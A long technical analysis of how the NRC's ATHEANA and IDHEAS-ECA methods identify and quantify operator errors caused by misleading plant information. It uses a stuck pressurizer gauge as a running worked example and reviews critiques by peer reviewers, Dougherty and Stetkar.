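The tables led the team to consider a false level reading, but someone who knew the plant had to point out that one sensor served both the gauge and the controller. The NRC describes the tables as guidance and does not assume that they are complete or that a given feature always produces a given error. There is also no threshold for answering "yes". A determined team could think of a way for most failed instruments to mislead somebody, so it still has to judge which scenarios are believable.

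Simulator exercises can partly check whether a context misleads operators. Trainers can stop a scenario at a key point and ask operators what they think is happening and what they expect to see next. The NRC advises against using the results directly as failure rates, but they can show that a context expected to mislead operators does not. A success can also be misleading if the crew solved the problem only because one member happened to know how a particular sensor worked.

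The NRC cites a 1994 study by Roth, Mumaw and Lewis, who put crews from two plants through two difficult simulated emergencies, 38 runs in total. About 10% of the crews never reached a correct understanding of the situation. This supports the idea that a well-chosen scenario can mislead trained operators, but the study did not test whether an ATHEANA team would have thought of these scenarios.

According to the NRC, the search is the only part of ATHEANA that takes significantly more effort than other methods. Mapping the procedures is slow, although a plant only has to repeat it if the procedures change. Many plants find it harder to get several specialists together for long enough.

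### The peer review and later changes

In June 1998, four outside specialists in human reliability and risk, Hollnagel, Cacciabue, Straeter and Lewis, reviewed a draft of ATHEANA at a two-day meeting in Seattle. The method's developers, Forester, Ramey-Smith and colleagues, selected the main comments and replied to them in *Discussion of Comments from a Peer Review*.

All four reviewers thought ATHEANA was a significant contribution. One saw its real value as a systematic way to explore how actions fail, which might work better as a simpler tool separate from the calculation of probabilities. But the reviewers questioned whether plants could or would use it. One called it "very cumbersome and presumably very costly" and too dependent on experts. Another expected results to vary widely between users. A third objection was that the method works because of its diverse, experienced team, which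 few organizations could assemble without a clear benefit.

The most serious doubt about the search came from a reviewer who expected some of the most important unsafe actions to result from subtle interactions that even a good team with plenty of time would find very hard to imagine. The reviewer also thought only wider use could show how many important actions the method would find that existing PRAs had missed.

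In their reply, Forester and colleagues accepted that a careful analysis would need significant resources but thought the effort could be made manageable. They agreed that analysts needed more guidance to get consistent results, and proposed software support, better ways to set priorities and a quick reference guide. They conceded that it "remains to be seen" whether the method would find many events that greatly raise the calculated risk, but argued that understanding operators' vulnerabilities better would be worthwhile even if it did not. That is reasonable, but it does not answer the objection that a plant might get similar insights another way with fewer resources.

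A trial at a nuclear plant in 1997 had raised similar concerns. In their paper on the revised method, Forester and colleagues admit that the earlier guidance had too many places where "and then a miracle has to occur". The four searches and the tables linking plant behavior to error mechanisms were their main response. They conclude that the better guidance makes the method less complex and less demanding, but they don't compare the hours needed before and after. In the NRC's step-by-step chapter, the tables at the end take up 39 pages by themselves.

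The revision also did little about management and team characteristics, even though the NRC says that differences in how crews work together were perhaps the most important lesson from watching them in early trials. A crew that follows every procedure step strictly may respond too slowly to a fast accident, while a crew that departs from the procedures sooner may be vulnerable to a different kind of accident.

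The 2007 user's guide by Forester and colleagues is a simpler, standalone description of ATHEANA for HRA specialists, and it covers only prospective analysis. It has nine steps instead of ten, with no separate step for complicating factors. Analysts review the PSFs in Step 5, then look for deviations in Step 6 and screen out those not worth pursuing. The guide also includes advice on when to use the method, which the peer reviewers had requested. It keeps the tables of scenario features and patterns of readings that can cause trouble. These tables can help analysts think of a case like the stuck gauge, but analysts still need someone who knows what else the sensor controls.

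## How does ATHEANA turn an error-forcing context into a probability?

Some ATHEANA analyses don't need a probability. If managers only want to know whether anything could mislead a crew into stopping injection, a description of the stuck-gauge scenario is enough. If they are choosing between two designs, the NRC lets analysts rate the likelihood of an unsafe action as high, medium or low. For a PRA, however, analysts need a number, which they get by estimating three probabilities for each context.

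### The formula

In its 2000 report, the NRC sets out the calculation in words. For a given accident scenario, analysts estimate how likely the context is, how likely the unsafe action is in that context, and how likely the crew is to leave the mistake uncorrected until it does its damage. They multiply these three probabilities, then add the results for all the contexts. For a single unsafe action, this comes to:

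P(HFE | S) = Σᵢ P(EFCᵢ | S) × P(UA | EFCᵢ, S) × P(no recovery | EFCᵢ, UA, S)

S is the scenario, such as a small leak. EFCᵢ is one of the contexts, the vertical bar means "given", and Σᵢ means the sum over all the contexts. These include the nominal context, which is the accident as the PRA ordinarily assumes it. The contexts must not overlap, or the sum will count some accidents twice. When several unsafe actions can cause the same HFE, analysts also add up their contributions.

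The conditions after the bars matter because an operator who stops a pump, believing the system is full, will probably still believe it ten minutes later unless something changes. The NRC therefore considers it invalid to estimate the unsafe action and the failure to recover separately from the context or from each other.

In the 2007 user's guide, Forester and colleagues merge the last two terms into one HEP that already allows for recovery. In their worked example, a plant has lost the water supply to its steam generators, and the crew must cool the core by injecting water and letting it out through a relief valve. The accident follows its usual course 90% of the time and a much more difficult one 10% of the time. The crew fails to start the cooling with probability 0.01 in the usual context and 0.1 in the difficult one. It stops the cooling too early with probability 0.0001 in the usual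 context and 0.01 in the difficult one. The total is:

0.9 × (0.01 + 0.0001) + 0.1 × (0.1 + 0.01) = 0.020

The difficult context contributes 0.011, a little over half of the total, although it arises only one time in ten.

In another example from Forester and colleagues, no readings are false, but distracting alarms occur in half of the accidents and a quarter of the plant's crews are unusually slow and methodical. They suppose that a slow crew facing distracting alarms has an HEP of 0.3, compared with 0.005 in the nominal context. The combination has a probability of 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125, so it contributes 0.125 × 0.3 = 0.0375 to the overall HEP, more than seven times the nominal figure. They chose these numbers to illustrate the arithmetic, and they point out that the benefit in practice depends on finding contexts that are not too rare.

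### How likely is the context?

Analysts estimate the first term much as they estimate equipment failures. The NRC prefers statistics from operating experience, ideally from the same plant. Its next choice is engineering calculations, followed by experts' numerical estimates and finally their verbal judgments.

To estimate the probability of a false indication, the team needs to know how often the instrument fails, how long it is out of service for testing, and how often technicians leave it isolated or badly calibrated. The team also needs the probability that several instruments fail together. Suppose two gauges each have a one in 1,000 chance of reading falsely. If their faults are independent, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million. If a tenth of the faults affect both gauges, for example because the same technician calibrated them, the chance is about one in 10,000.

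When the readings are correct but resemble those of a different event, the team instead needs the frequency of the plant condition itself, such as leaks within a narrow range of sizes. PRA models often don't divide accidents that finely.

The context also includes PSFs. Some follow directly from the plant conditions. If no procedure covers a slow leak with a false level reading, the lack of guidance has a probability of 1 whenever that leak occurs. For others, such as a night shift or an unusual crew, analysts can take probabilities from plant records. Habits and informal rules are harder to quantify. In its 1999 letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted that analysts could estimate the likelihood of plant conditions, but thought PSFs were much more difficult and wanted the NRC to demonstrate that the task was feasible.

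### How likely is the unsafe action?

When a context is so compelling that the unsafe action is virtually certain, the NRC recommends a probability of 0.5, with an uncertainty range of 0.5 to 1.0. Its example is failed or misleading plant information that meets the criteria in the procedure, when operators have little or nothing to check it against and the action is normal for what they believe is happening. The stuck gauge is close to this example.

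The NRC assigns a virtually certain action the lowest value in its range, which seems odd, and explains only that it does not want to demand much precision at this stage. This understates the probability by at most a factor of two, which is small compared with the other uncertainties. Deciding that a context is compelling has a much larger effect. If crews wrongly stop injection in one ordinary leak out of a thousand, moving a case into the compelling class raises the estimated probability of that error 500-fold.

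At the other extreme, a context may add nothing to the ordinary chance of error, and analysts then use the existing PRA's HRA method. Most contexts fall between these extremes. For these, the NRC prefers to rely on the plant's simulator trainers, who have watched many crews. If a consistent fraction of crews took the unsafe action in similar conditions, analysts use that fraction to guide their estimate.

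If the trainers have not seen anything similar, the team can run new simulator trials. In an early demonstration of ATHEANA, the result surprised everyone, including the trainers, who added the scenario to the next year's training. But a single plant has few crews, so its trials can't give a precise probability. If ten crews all avoid the mistake, the failure probability could still be as high as about 0.26, at 95% confidence.

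Analysts who have no trainers or simulator can use HEART, a general method that J. C. Williams described in 1988. They pick the generic task that best matches the action and multiply its failure probability by factors for bad conditions. The failure probability is 0.55 for a totally unfamiliar task done at speed, 0.16 for a complex task that needs a high level of comprehension, and 0.003 for restoring a system by following a procedure, with some checking. Each factor has a maximum, such as 17 for an unfamiliar situation and 4 for poor or ambiguous feedback.

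HEART leaves a lot to the analyst's judgment. One analyst might treat stopping injection as a procedural task in an unfamiliar situation with poor feedback, and get 0.003 × 17 × 4 = 0.20. Another might call it a complex task with poor feedback, and get 0.16 × 4 = 0.64. The NRC tells analysts to use no more than two or three factors, to avoid counting the same problem twice, and to have any result of 0.1 or more reviewed. These rules prevent some inflated estimates, but both calculations comply with them.

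HEART assigns its lowest error probability to responding to commands when an automated supervisory system provides an "accurate interpretation of the system state". The NRC's HEART tables have no entry for a supervisory system that interprets the state wrongly.

The NRC also suggests SLIM, the success likelihood index method. Analysts weight each factor by its importance, rate how strongly it is present, and combine the results into an index. They convert the index to a probability by comparing it with tasks whose probabilities they know. They can do this in stages, first estimating whether the context triggers an error mechanism and then whether the mechanism leads to the unsafe action.

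To help with the second stage, the NRC lists mechanisms and conditions it considers very likely to lead to an unsafe action, including fixation, confirmation bias, garden-path events and misleading information. It ranked them by the number and severity of past events in which they appeared. The ranking has the same hindsight problem as the incident studies.

### Recovery and the seven cues at Oconee 3

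To estimate the third term, analysts list the alarms, plant changes and new arrivals that could make the crew reconsider, and compare them with the time available. They then estimate the probability that the crew will fail to recover despite all of these cues. The NRC has no formula for this, but uses the Oconee 3 incident of March 1991 to show why multiplying the probabilities for each cue can give a badly wrong result.

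The reactor was shut down, and operators were about to test a valve on a line from the cooling system to an emergency sump. They had fitted a cover plate and verified that it was in place, so they had no reason to expect a leak when they opened the valve. The water level in the reactor then began to fall. The NRC lists seven cues:

| Cue | Crew's response |
|---|---|
| High-level alarm in the emergency sump | None, because this small sump routinely fills and is pumped out |
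| Reactor vessel level at 20 inches and falling | Suspected the level transmitter |
| High-level alarm in the building's normal sump | Suspected washing work |
| Ultrasonic low-level alarm | Began to investigate and entered the procedure for a loss of cooling |
| High pressure in the reactor building, with radiation rising | None |
| Falling, unsteady current in a cooling pump | Stopped the pump and opened valves from a water storage tank |
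| No sign that the system was refilling | Closed the tank valves and sent someone to close the sump line |

An analyst who treats the cues as independent might give the crew a 0.1 chance of missing the first alarm, since it could indicate ordinary leakage. A falling vessel level is much clearer evidence, so the analyst takes 0.003 from a standard handbook. The next three cues get 0.1 each, which seems cautious. If damage would occur by the time of the sixth cue, the probability of no recovery is:

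0.1 × 0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0000003

That is 3 in 10 million. The real crew went through all seven cues, over about 23 minutes, before checking the line they had opened. One incident can't establish a probability, but by 1991 reactors had had far too few shutdowns for anyone to expect a failure that rare. The calculation goes wrong because the same belief affected how the crew interpreted every cue. Operators who were sure they had sealed the line had a reason to look for another explanation each time.

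Assuming complete dependence would also be wrong, because the fourth cue started an investigation and the sixth led the crew to act. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew has a 0.1 chance of missing the first cue and then a 0.5 chance of dismissing each of the next four. The probability of no recovery would be 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.006, which is roughly 20,000 times the independent estimate.

### The stuck gauge in numbers

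The example below applies the formula to the stuck pressurizer gauge, which reads 55% while a slow leak drains the system. Its numbers are illustrative and do not describe any real plant.

| Term | Probability | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A small leak is slow enough to be confusing | 0.2 | Assumed share of small leaks |
| The sensor is isolated, so the gauge is stuck | 0.003 | HEART's value for restoring a system, assuming nobody finds the fault before the next maintenance |
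| The crew stops injection | 0.5 | The NRC's value for a compelling context |
| The crew does not restart it in time | 0.2 | Most cues are easy to explain away, but there is plenty of time |

The first two rows give the probability of the context, 0.0006. Multiplying all four gives 0.00006, or 6 failures in every 100,000 small leaks. Suppose the probability that the crew wrongly stops injection and fails to recover is 0.0001 in all other small leaks. The stuck gauge then accounts for more than a third of all failures, although it is present in only 0.06% of small leaks.

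The result depends most on how the analyst treats recovery. An analyst who treated the back-panel gauge, falling pressure, rising sump level and shrinking margin to boiling as four independent cues, each with a 0.1 chance of failing to alert the crew, would replace 0.2 with 0.0001 and so divide the result by 2,000. The other inputs have smaller effects. If maintenance takes place every 18 months, a monthly comparison with the back-panel gauge would cut the time a fault can stay hidden by a factor of 18, and the result would fall to about 0.000003. Raising the 0.5 to 1.0 only doubles the result.

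### Dougherty's recalculation

Ed Dougherty, a risk analyst, raised both of these issues in an attack on an earlier ATHEANA example, from 1996. Dougherty, in *Human errors of commission revisited*, which a journal accepted in April 1997, argued that the ATHEANA team had greatly exaggerated the risk. In the example, a plant has a small leak, its level and pressure indications stick high, and the crew stops injection and does not restart it. The two estimates are:

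| | ATHEANA example | Dougherty |
|---|---|---|
| Small leaks per year | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| False level indication | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two of four pressure indicators stuck high | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Crew stops injection and does not recover | 0.15 | 0.00025 |
| Core damage per year | 1.5 in 100,000 | 2.5 in 100 million |

Dougherty also disputed some of the numbers that the two estimates share. The ATHEANA team had assumed that nobody would check the pressure indicators for 18 months, whereas Dougherty thought a month was more likely. But his main objection was to the 0.15, which was based only on the chance that the accident would happen between 2 and 6 a.m. In effect, the team had assumed that every crew would fail during those hours and that none would recover.

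Dougherty started instead from INTENT, an older method for errors of commission, whose values for misinterpreting symptoms have a mean of 0.032. Dougherty multiplied this mean by 6 to allow for the early hours, by 0.5 for the shift technical advisor (an engineer who provides a second opinion), and by 0.14 for the support center that managers and specialists staff within about an hour. The result was 0.013. Multiplying by 0.14 twice more, for later cues, reduced it to 0.00025.

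The criticism of the 0.15 is convincing. The time of day alone is a poor guide to whether a crew will believe a false reading, and the example ignored procedures, written after Three Mile Island, that repeatedly direct crews to check the flow of water and the state of the core. Damage would also take several hours. But Dougherty's own figure is less secure. It is 600 times lower than the ATHEANA team's, and the two factors for later cues account for a factor of about 50 in that difference. They allow for some dependence between the cues, but they assume that each new set of cues would correct six out of seven crews that still held the wrong belief, which Oconee gives reason to doubt.

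Dougherty's account of Fort Calhoun offers some support to each side. It also identifies a specific false belief that is missing from the NRC's summary of the incident. During the leak in July 1992, the pressure gauge on the front panel read too high, so the coolant seemed further from boiling than it was. The crew followed the procedure and shut down two of the three injection pumps. Two accurate gauges were on a back panel. The technical advisor found the mismatch on a computer display and reported it, but the supervisor believed the panel operator, whom he knew better.

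The independent check therefore detected the false reading but did not correct the crew's belief. Dougherty stresses that the mistake had little effect, because the plant could tolerate it for a long time and the procedures worked well for the leak anyway. This is good evidence of a large margin for error at the plant, but one successful outcome can't show that the chance of never recovering is as low as 0.00025. Dougherty nevertheless concludes that the risk from this kind of error is negligible, as risk analysts had always assumed.

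### Expert elicitation

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards reviewed the late draft in 1999 and found the qualitative part well advanced, but wrote that the quantitative part "still needs significant development". It considered the guidance on probabilities very general. Nobody had adapted HEART, which was several years older than ATHEANA, to the new method. The committee also noted that the draft did not build on the large body of work on obtaining estimates from experts. It expected a more serious attempt at quantification to show that many details of the search had no effect on the answer, so analysts could leave them out.

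The May 2000 edition still offered HEART and SLIM, and it proposed no new guidelines for turning trainers' judgments into probabilities. Forester, Bley and colleagues (2004) described the replacement in *Expert elicitation approach for performing ATHEANA quantification*, in which a group of informed people directly estimates the probability of each unsafe action. The 2007 guide made this the standard ATHEANA approach. IDHEAS-ECA, by contrast, supplies a value for misleading information.

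Forester and colleagues recommend that three to six experts, including operators and trainers, meet in one room with a facilitator. The group discusses the evidence before any numbers. An operator who is asked for the chance of failing to start a pump will explain why he can't possibly fail, but he may answer quite differently if the facilitator describes the readings and asks "What will you do now?" The group agrees on a list of evidence, and each expert then says how difficult the action would be and why.

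The experts next convert difficulty into probability using reference points. These are 1.0 if every crew would fail, 0.5 for "likely", 0.1 for "infrequently", 0.01 for "unlikely", and 0.001 if failure is almost inconceivable. Each expert gives the highest believable value, then the lowest, then the most likely, and then a rough shape for the distribution. The range shows how unsure the expert is about the right value.

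The order is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number mentioned. It also encourages wider ranges. In studies that Forester and colleagues cite, people gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, and about half of the ranges missed it. The facilitator challenges the estimates, and experts can change them after hearing the others' reasons. The group then agrees on a single distribution, checks that the actions with the highest HEPs are the hardest, and records its reasoning.

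Forester and colleagues admit that no method of combining the experts' estimates is demonstrably correct. If three experts give 0.001, 0.01 and 0.5, the ordinary average is 0.17, but the geometric average, the cube root of their product, is 0.017. The ordinary average depends heavily on the highest estimate, while the geometric average gives more weight to the low ones. The process relies on discussion to reach a distribution that the whole group can accept. A group can also agree because one member is persuasive, so the facilitator has to make everyone present their own evidence.

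The process also has no detailed model of dependence. Experts have to judge how an earlier failure affects later actions, and they include the chance of recovery in their estimates. This avoids the mechanical multiplication that fails at Oconee. But two groups may assume different amounts of dependence, and the stuck-gauge example shows how much this can change the result.

The NRC used such estimates, from a shortened form of ATHEANA, in its research on pressurized thermal shock. This happens when cold water suddenly chills a reactor vessel that is still under pressure, which can crack it. The research contributed to the conclusion that the agency could relax its rule on the hazard without adding significant risk. The NRC also still uses expert judgment more widely. *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (Xing and Morrow, 2024) gives its staff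 a process to use when data are sparse or do not apply.

Critics regard expert elicitation as guesswork. A common reply is that decisions have to be made anyway and expert opinion is better than nothing, but Forester and colleagues recognize that this does not satisfy the critics. Their answer is to ask experts what they know and have a trained analyst lead the work of converting that knowledge into probabilities. They also cite studies in which experienced weather forecasters gave probabilities that agreed very well with what happened. However, forecasters make predictions every day and soon find out whether they were right, while experts who estimate how often a stuck gauge will lead crews to stop injection may never see a real case.

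## How does IDHEAS-ECA put a number on misleading information?

An ATHEANA team estimates the chance of an unsafe action by questioning operators and trainers. An IDHEAS-ECA analyst describes the scenario, selects the features that apply, and takes the numbers from published tables. If key information is misleading, the starting value is 0.3.

### Five failure modes and 20 factors

An IDHEAS-ECA analysis has eight steps. In the first four, the analyst writes an account of the scenario, defines the HFE, and works out how the crew could fail and what would make failure more likely. For the account, the NRC suggests asking, among other questions, what information could lead people to a wrong diagnosis. Steps 5 to 7 produce the HEP, and Step 8 deals with uncertainty and with dependence between HFEs.

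The analyst identifies the critical tasks, which are those the crew must complete for the whole action to succeed. The NRC recommends starting with a single task and adding more only if conditions differ between parts of the action. Each task can fail through up to five cognitive failure modes (CFMs):

- Detection fails if the crew misses a cue or does not gather the information it needs.
- Understanding fails if the crew has the information but makes the wrong sense of it.
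- Decisionmaking fails if the crew chooses the wrong plan.
- Action execution fails if the crew carries out the plan wrongly.
- Interteam coordination fails if separate teams, such as the control room crew and workers elsewhere in the plant, do not work together properly.

Twenty PIFs describe the context. Three of them set a base probability for each failure mode: the availability and reliability of information, the familiarity of the scenario, and the complexity of the task. The other 17, which include procedures, training, staffing and fatigue, multiply that probability. Each PIF has a list of attributes, such as a procedure that lacks details, and the analyst selects the ones that apply. Every attribute makes failure more likely, so good conditions lower the estimate only by removing or reducing attributes that would otherwise apply.

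### The equations

For each failure mode, the analyst first combines the three base factors:

P_base = 1 − (1 − P_INF) × (1 − P_SF) × (1 − P_TC)

P_INF, P_SF and P_TC are the table values for information, scenario familiarity and task complexity. If no attribute of these three factors applies, the analyst uses a minimum value of 0.0001 for detection and execution and 0.001 for the other three modes. The NRC assumes that a crew whose members check each other's work cannot have an error probability lower than this.

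The other factors then adjust the base:

P_CFM = P_base × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / Re

Each weight w is the error rate with an attribute present divided by the rate without it. A weight of 1 has no effect. Weights of 3 and 5 combine to 7, because the equation adds their effects instead of multiplying them. The recovery factor Re is 1 unless the analyst has a reason to credit the crew with catching the mistake.

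The remaining equations combine the failure modes into tasks, and the tasks into an HEP:

P_task = 1 − (1 − P_CFM1) × (1 − P_CFM2) × …

P_c = 1 − (1 − P_task1) × (1 − P_task2) × …

HEP = 1 − (1 − P_c) × (1 − P_t)

P_c covers mistakes by a crew that has enough time. P_t is the probability that the time required exceeds the time available:

P_t = P(T_required > T_available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] × g(t) dt

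F(t) is the probability that the crew finishes within time t, and g(t) is the probability density of the time available.

In one of the NRC's worked examples, a crew has to cool the core by injecting water and letting it out through relief valves. The failure probability is 0.003 for detection, because several signals compete for attention, and the minimum of 0.001 for understanding. It is 0.001 × 1.2 for decisionmaking, because of emotional stress, and 0.001 × 3 for execution, because the crew has many steps to perform and feels short of time. These add up to a P_c of 0.0082. The crew needs 8 to 11 minutes and has 18 to 22, so P_t is about 0.00005 and the HEP stays at 0.0082. If a key reading were misleading and the analyst raised understanding to 0.3, the HEP would be about 0.31.

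P_t can matter more when the time needed is closer to the time available. In another NRC example, the typical crew needs 20 minutes and typically has 30. P_t is about 0.0001 if the time available is fixed, but 0.025 if it varies according to one common statistical distribution. However, P_t describes crews that run out of time while trying to finish. A crew that stops injection because it believes the job is done has not run out of time, so misleading information mainly affects P_c.

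### The levels of unreliable information

The NRC defines four levels of unreliable information:

| Level | Description | Base probability |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The crew knows the source could be temporarily unreliable, or the information changes before the crew uses it | 0.01 |
| Moderate | The source could be unreliable and the crew will probably recognize this, or key pieces of information conflict | 0.05 |
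| High | Key information is highly uncertain | 0.1 |
| Extreme | Key information is misleading or inaccurate | 0.3 |

Analysts can also choose a point between two levels, and the method's software interpolates. Missing information has a separate scale, which rises to 0.2 when a key indication is missing or masked. It makes sense for a false reading to have a higher value than a missing one, because a crew facing a blank gauge knows it lacks a reading.

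These values apply only to understanding and decisionmaking, which fits the stuck-gauge example. An operator who reads 55% from the faulty pressurizer gauge has detected the reading correctly. The mistake is to believe that the pressurizer is more than half full.

The NRC gives a weight of 14 to inadequate training on information sources and how they fail, but applies it only to detection, so an analyst can't use it to raise the estimated chance that a crew will believe a false reading.

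Choosing the right level can also be hard, because it depends partly on what the crew knows. The Crystal River crew believed the spray valve light even though they had been warned about it. An analyst working before the incident could reasonably have chosen 0.05 because of the warning, while one working afterwards would be tempted to choose 0.3.

Accurate readings that resemble a different event are also hard to classify. They seem to count as "misleading", because the NRC lists that word separately from "inaccurate". But they could also plausibly fit entries in its tables for the other two base factors, such as conflicting cues (0.1) or a mental model that does not match the situation (0.026). Two careful analysts could therefore choose values that differ by a factor of more than ten before they consider training or procedures.

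### The stuck gauge in IDHEAS-ECA

An analyst could treat the HFE in the stuck-gauge example as the failure of one critical task, which is to judge whether the conditions for stopping injection have been met and act accordingly. The control room crew does this task alone, so interteam coordination does not apply.

The gauge is misleading, so understanding gets 0.3. The table gives the same value for decisionmaking, and an analyst who follows it mechanically will charge both:

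1 − (1 − 0.3) × (1 − 0.3) = 0.51

Detection and execution, at their minimum values, add only about 0.0001.

The analyst then considers the weights. The largest relevant one is 30, for procedures that give no guidance to seek confirmatory data when the data may mislead. It applies here because the procedure does not tell the crew to compare the main gauge with the one on the back panel. A weight of 10 is for a crew that has not been trained to seek confirmation before dismissing critical data. Both weights apply to understanding and decisionmaking. Two others, of 2 each, apply only to understanding. One is for a system too complex or opaque for people to predict its behavior, and the other is for a system whose failure modes are not apparent to them.

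The table below shows what these weights do to the probability of failed understanding, first for slightly unreliable information and then for misleading information:

| Attributes that apply | Combined weight | Base of 0.01 | Base of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| Opaque behavior | 2 | 0.02 | 0.6 |
| Opaque behavior and opaque failure modes | 3 | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| No training to seek confirmation | 10 | 0.1 | 3 |
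| No guidance to seek confirmation | 30 | 0.3 | 9 |
| Neither guidance nor training | 39 | 0.39 | 11.7 |

A probability can't exceed 1, so the last three results for misleading information can only mean certain failure. SPAR-H has a correction that keeps results below 1, which would turn a base of 0.3 and a multiplier of 30 into 0.93. The IDHEAS-ECA equation has no such correction, so with a base of 0.3, any combined weight above about 3.3 gives a result above 1.

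Once the result reaches the ceiling, the method cannot distinguish bad situations from worse ones. Suppose a plant has neither the guidance nor the training, and its managers add the training. The calculated value falls from 11.7 to 9, which still means certain failure, so the training appears to have no effect. If they also add the guidance, the result drops to 0.3. If the information were only slightly unreliable, the same training would reduce the probability of failure from 0.39 to 0.3.

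It is also hard to believe that every crew would fail. Some would probably check the back-panel gauge without a written instruction, and the Dresden crew recognized that a valve light was false.

### Counting the same mistake twice

The result of 0.51 is too high because it counts one mistake twice. The NRC defines each failure mode on the assumption that the earlier ones did not occur. A failure of decisionmaking therefore means the crew understood the situation correctly and still chose the wrong action. In the example, the crew stops injection because it believes the pressurizer has enough water, which is a failure of understanding.

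The analyst should therefore assign the 0.3 to understanding alone. Decisionmaking is still included at its minimum of 0.001, because the crew still has to decide whether to stop the pumps. The HEP before any weights are applied is then about 0.30.

In other cases, the 0.3 applies to decisionmaking. For example, a crew might correctly diagnose a leak but then make a mistake in deciding which of two tanks to use as a water source, because a false level reading leads it to choose one that is nearly empty. Applying the 0.3 to both modes would make sense only if misleading information could cause two separate mistakes, first about what is happening and then about what to do.

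Different factors can also overlap. The NRC tells analysts to assess the three base factors first and then leave out any attribute that describes a difficulty already counted. For example, if a procedure offers several strategies, the analyst should count this as task complexity and not also add a weight for a procedure that requires judgment.

The weight of 30 may involve a similar overlap, because its description already assumes that the data may mislead. If the weight came from comparing people who had misleading data and no guidance with people who had sound data, it includes the effect of the misleading data, and multiplying it by 0.3 would count that effect twice. If both groups had misleading data and only one had guidance, multiplying would be correct.

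For HFEs that matter to the plant's risk, the NRC recommends repeating the calculation with and without a doubtful attribute. In the stuck-gauge example, the result is 0.3 without the weight for missing guidance and 1 with it.

### Comparison with ATHEANA's 0.5

IDHEAS-ECA's 0.3 and the 0.5 that ATHEANA analysts use for a compelling context describe different situations. ATHEANA's value applies when the crew has little or nothing to check the false information against. The 0.3 does not depend on that condition, and IDHEAS-ECA accounts for missing guidance or training later, through the weights.

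If the procedure told crews to compare the two gauges, an IDHEAS-ECA analyst would use 0.3, and an ATHEANA team would probably no longer call the context compelling. Without that instruction, IDHEAS-ECA gives a failure probability of 1 and ATHEANA gives 0.5. So IDHEAS-ECA can give the higher result in the kind of case ATHEANA's 0.5 was meant for.

The two methods also treat recovery differently. ATHEANA's 0.5 does not include it. According to the NRC, the IDHEAS-ECA values come from data on people who checked their own work or had colleagues check it, so they already include some recovery. An analyst who multiplied 0.3 by ATHEANA's separate probability of no recovery could credit the crew twice for the same checks.

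### A probability without a frequency

The main limit of the 0.3 is that it applies only when the information is already misleading. IDHEAS-ECA does not estimate how often a technician leaves a sensor isolated or how often a leak is slow enough to confuse the crew.

In the ATHEANA version of the example, the slow leak and the stuck gauge occur together in 0.0006 of small leaks. Multiplying this by the conditional probability gives the contribution to the HEP, before any separate credit for recovery:

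| Probability that the crew stops injection | Failures per small leak |
|---|---|
| 0.3 (IDHEAS-ECA, no added weights) | 0.00018 |
| 0.5 (ATHEANA, compelling context) | 0.0003 |
| 1 (IDHEAS-ECA, no guidance to seek confirmation) | 0.0006 |

The highest result is only about three times the lowest, whereas a monthly gauge check would change the result by a factor of 18. An analyst who applied the 0.3 to every small leak, ignoring how rarely the gauge is stuck, would overstate this contribution by a factor of about 1,700.

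This limit matters less when IDHEAS-ECA is used to assess events and faults that have already been found, which is one of its main uses. If inspectors discover that a gauge was isolated for six months, its failure is known, so no one has to estimate the probability of it. The staff can then use the method to estimate how a crew would have coped with an accident during those months. For a prospective PRA, the analyst must first find the misleading situation and estimate its frequency from other data.

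An earlier version of the method gave little help with finding such situations. In *Comments on RIL-2020-02*, Stetkar (2020) objected that the guidance seemed to treat the PRA model as fixed and expect analysts only to supply probabilities for the HFEs already in it. Stetkar wanted analysts to look for variations on the modeled accidents that could change how people perform, and to add new HFEs where necessary.

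The NRC put this advice into the 2022 version, in wording close to Stetkar's. That version also lets analysts split an HFE into separate events for different situations. An analyst could therefore model leaks with a working gauge separately from leaks with a stuck one, and use ATHEANA's more detailed questions about false indications to find the stuck-gauge case.

### Recovery, errors of commission and missing detail

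The NRC gives no reference values for the recovery factor. Analysts can credit recovery if the crew can still correct the mistake, has cues that reveal it, has someone responsible for noticing those cues, and gets the cues early enough. The stuck-gauge example arguably meets all four conditions, since the crew can restart the pumps and has plenty of time. But the analyst has to decide whether recovery makes the failure 2 or 20 times less likely.

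Those two figures are the ends of the range that experts estimated for IDHEAS At-Power, the 2017 method. They would reduce the 0.3 to 0.15 or 0.015. The NRC considers it premature to use such values in IDHEAS-ECA, because the experts had in mind trained crews following familiar procedures in a control room. It also warns that recovery is less likely when it depends on the same context as the original mistake, as it did at Oconee.

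The ceiling of 1 on probability makes recovery harder to handle. With a base of 0.3, a weight of 30 and a recovery factor of 5, the equation gives 9 / 5 = 1.8, which is capped at 1, so failure is still certain. If the analyst reduces the 9 to 1 before dividing, the result is 0.2. The equation does not specify whether to apply the ceiling before or after dividing, but the order determines whether the recovery credit has any effect here.

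Errors of commission are also hard to fit into the method. Drawing on the ATHEANA report, the NRC tells analysts to look for well-intentioned actions that directly disable a needed system. But it defines a critical task as something people must do to reach a safer state, which does not describe an action they should avoid, such as stopping injection too early. The example avoids this problem by treating the task as a judgment about whether to stop. Xing and colleagues, who describe the general methodology behind IDHEAS-ECA, list errors of commission among the areas that need more research.

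The general methodology also breaks failures down more finely. By Stetkar's count, a draft of it divided the five main failure modes into 28 intermediate and 68 detailed ones. IDHEAS-ECA keeps only the five main modes, which makes it quicker to use. Stetkar doubted that such a simple scheme would help analysts identify the most important causes of an HFE. For example, trusting a misleading gauge and misinterpreting an accurate one both count as failures of understanding, although they need different remedies.

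Some of the weights are placeholders, which the NRC set at 1.1 or 1.2 when it had evidence that an attribute harms performance but no usable error rates. Instruments or controls that do not behave as intended under special conditions, which could describe the stuck gauge, have a placeholder weight of 1.1. The true effect could be larger or smaller. The base probabilities and weights are also single numbers, without the ranges that ATHEANA's experts have to give.

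### Adding or multiplying the factors

IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of the 17 modifying factors, while SPAR-H and many other methods multiply them. Weights of 30 and 10 give 39 under the IDHEAS-ECA rule and 300 when multiplied. Starting from the minimum error probability of 0.001 for understanding, the results are 0.039 and 0.3. With misleading information, both rules give certain failure for these two weights.

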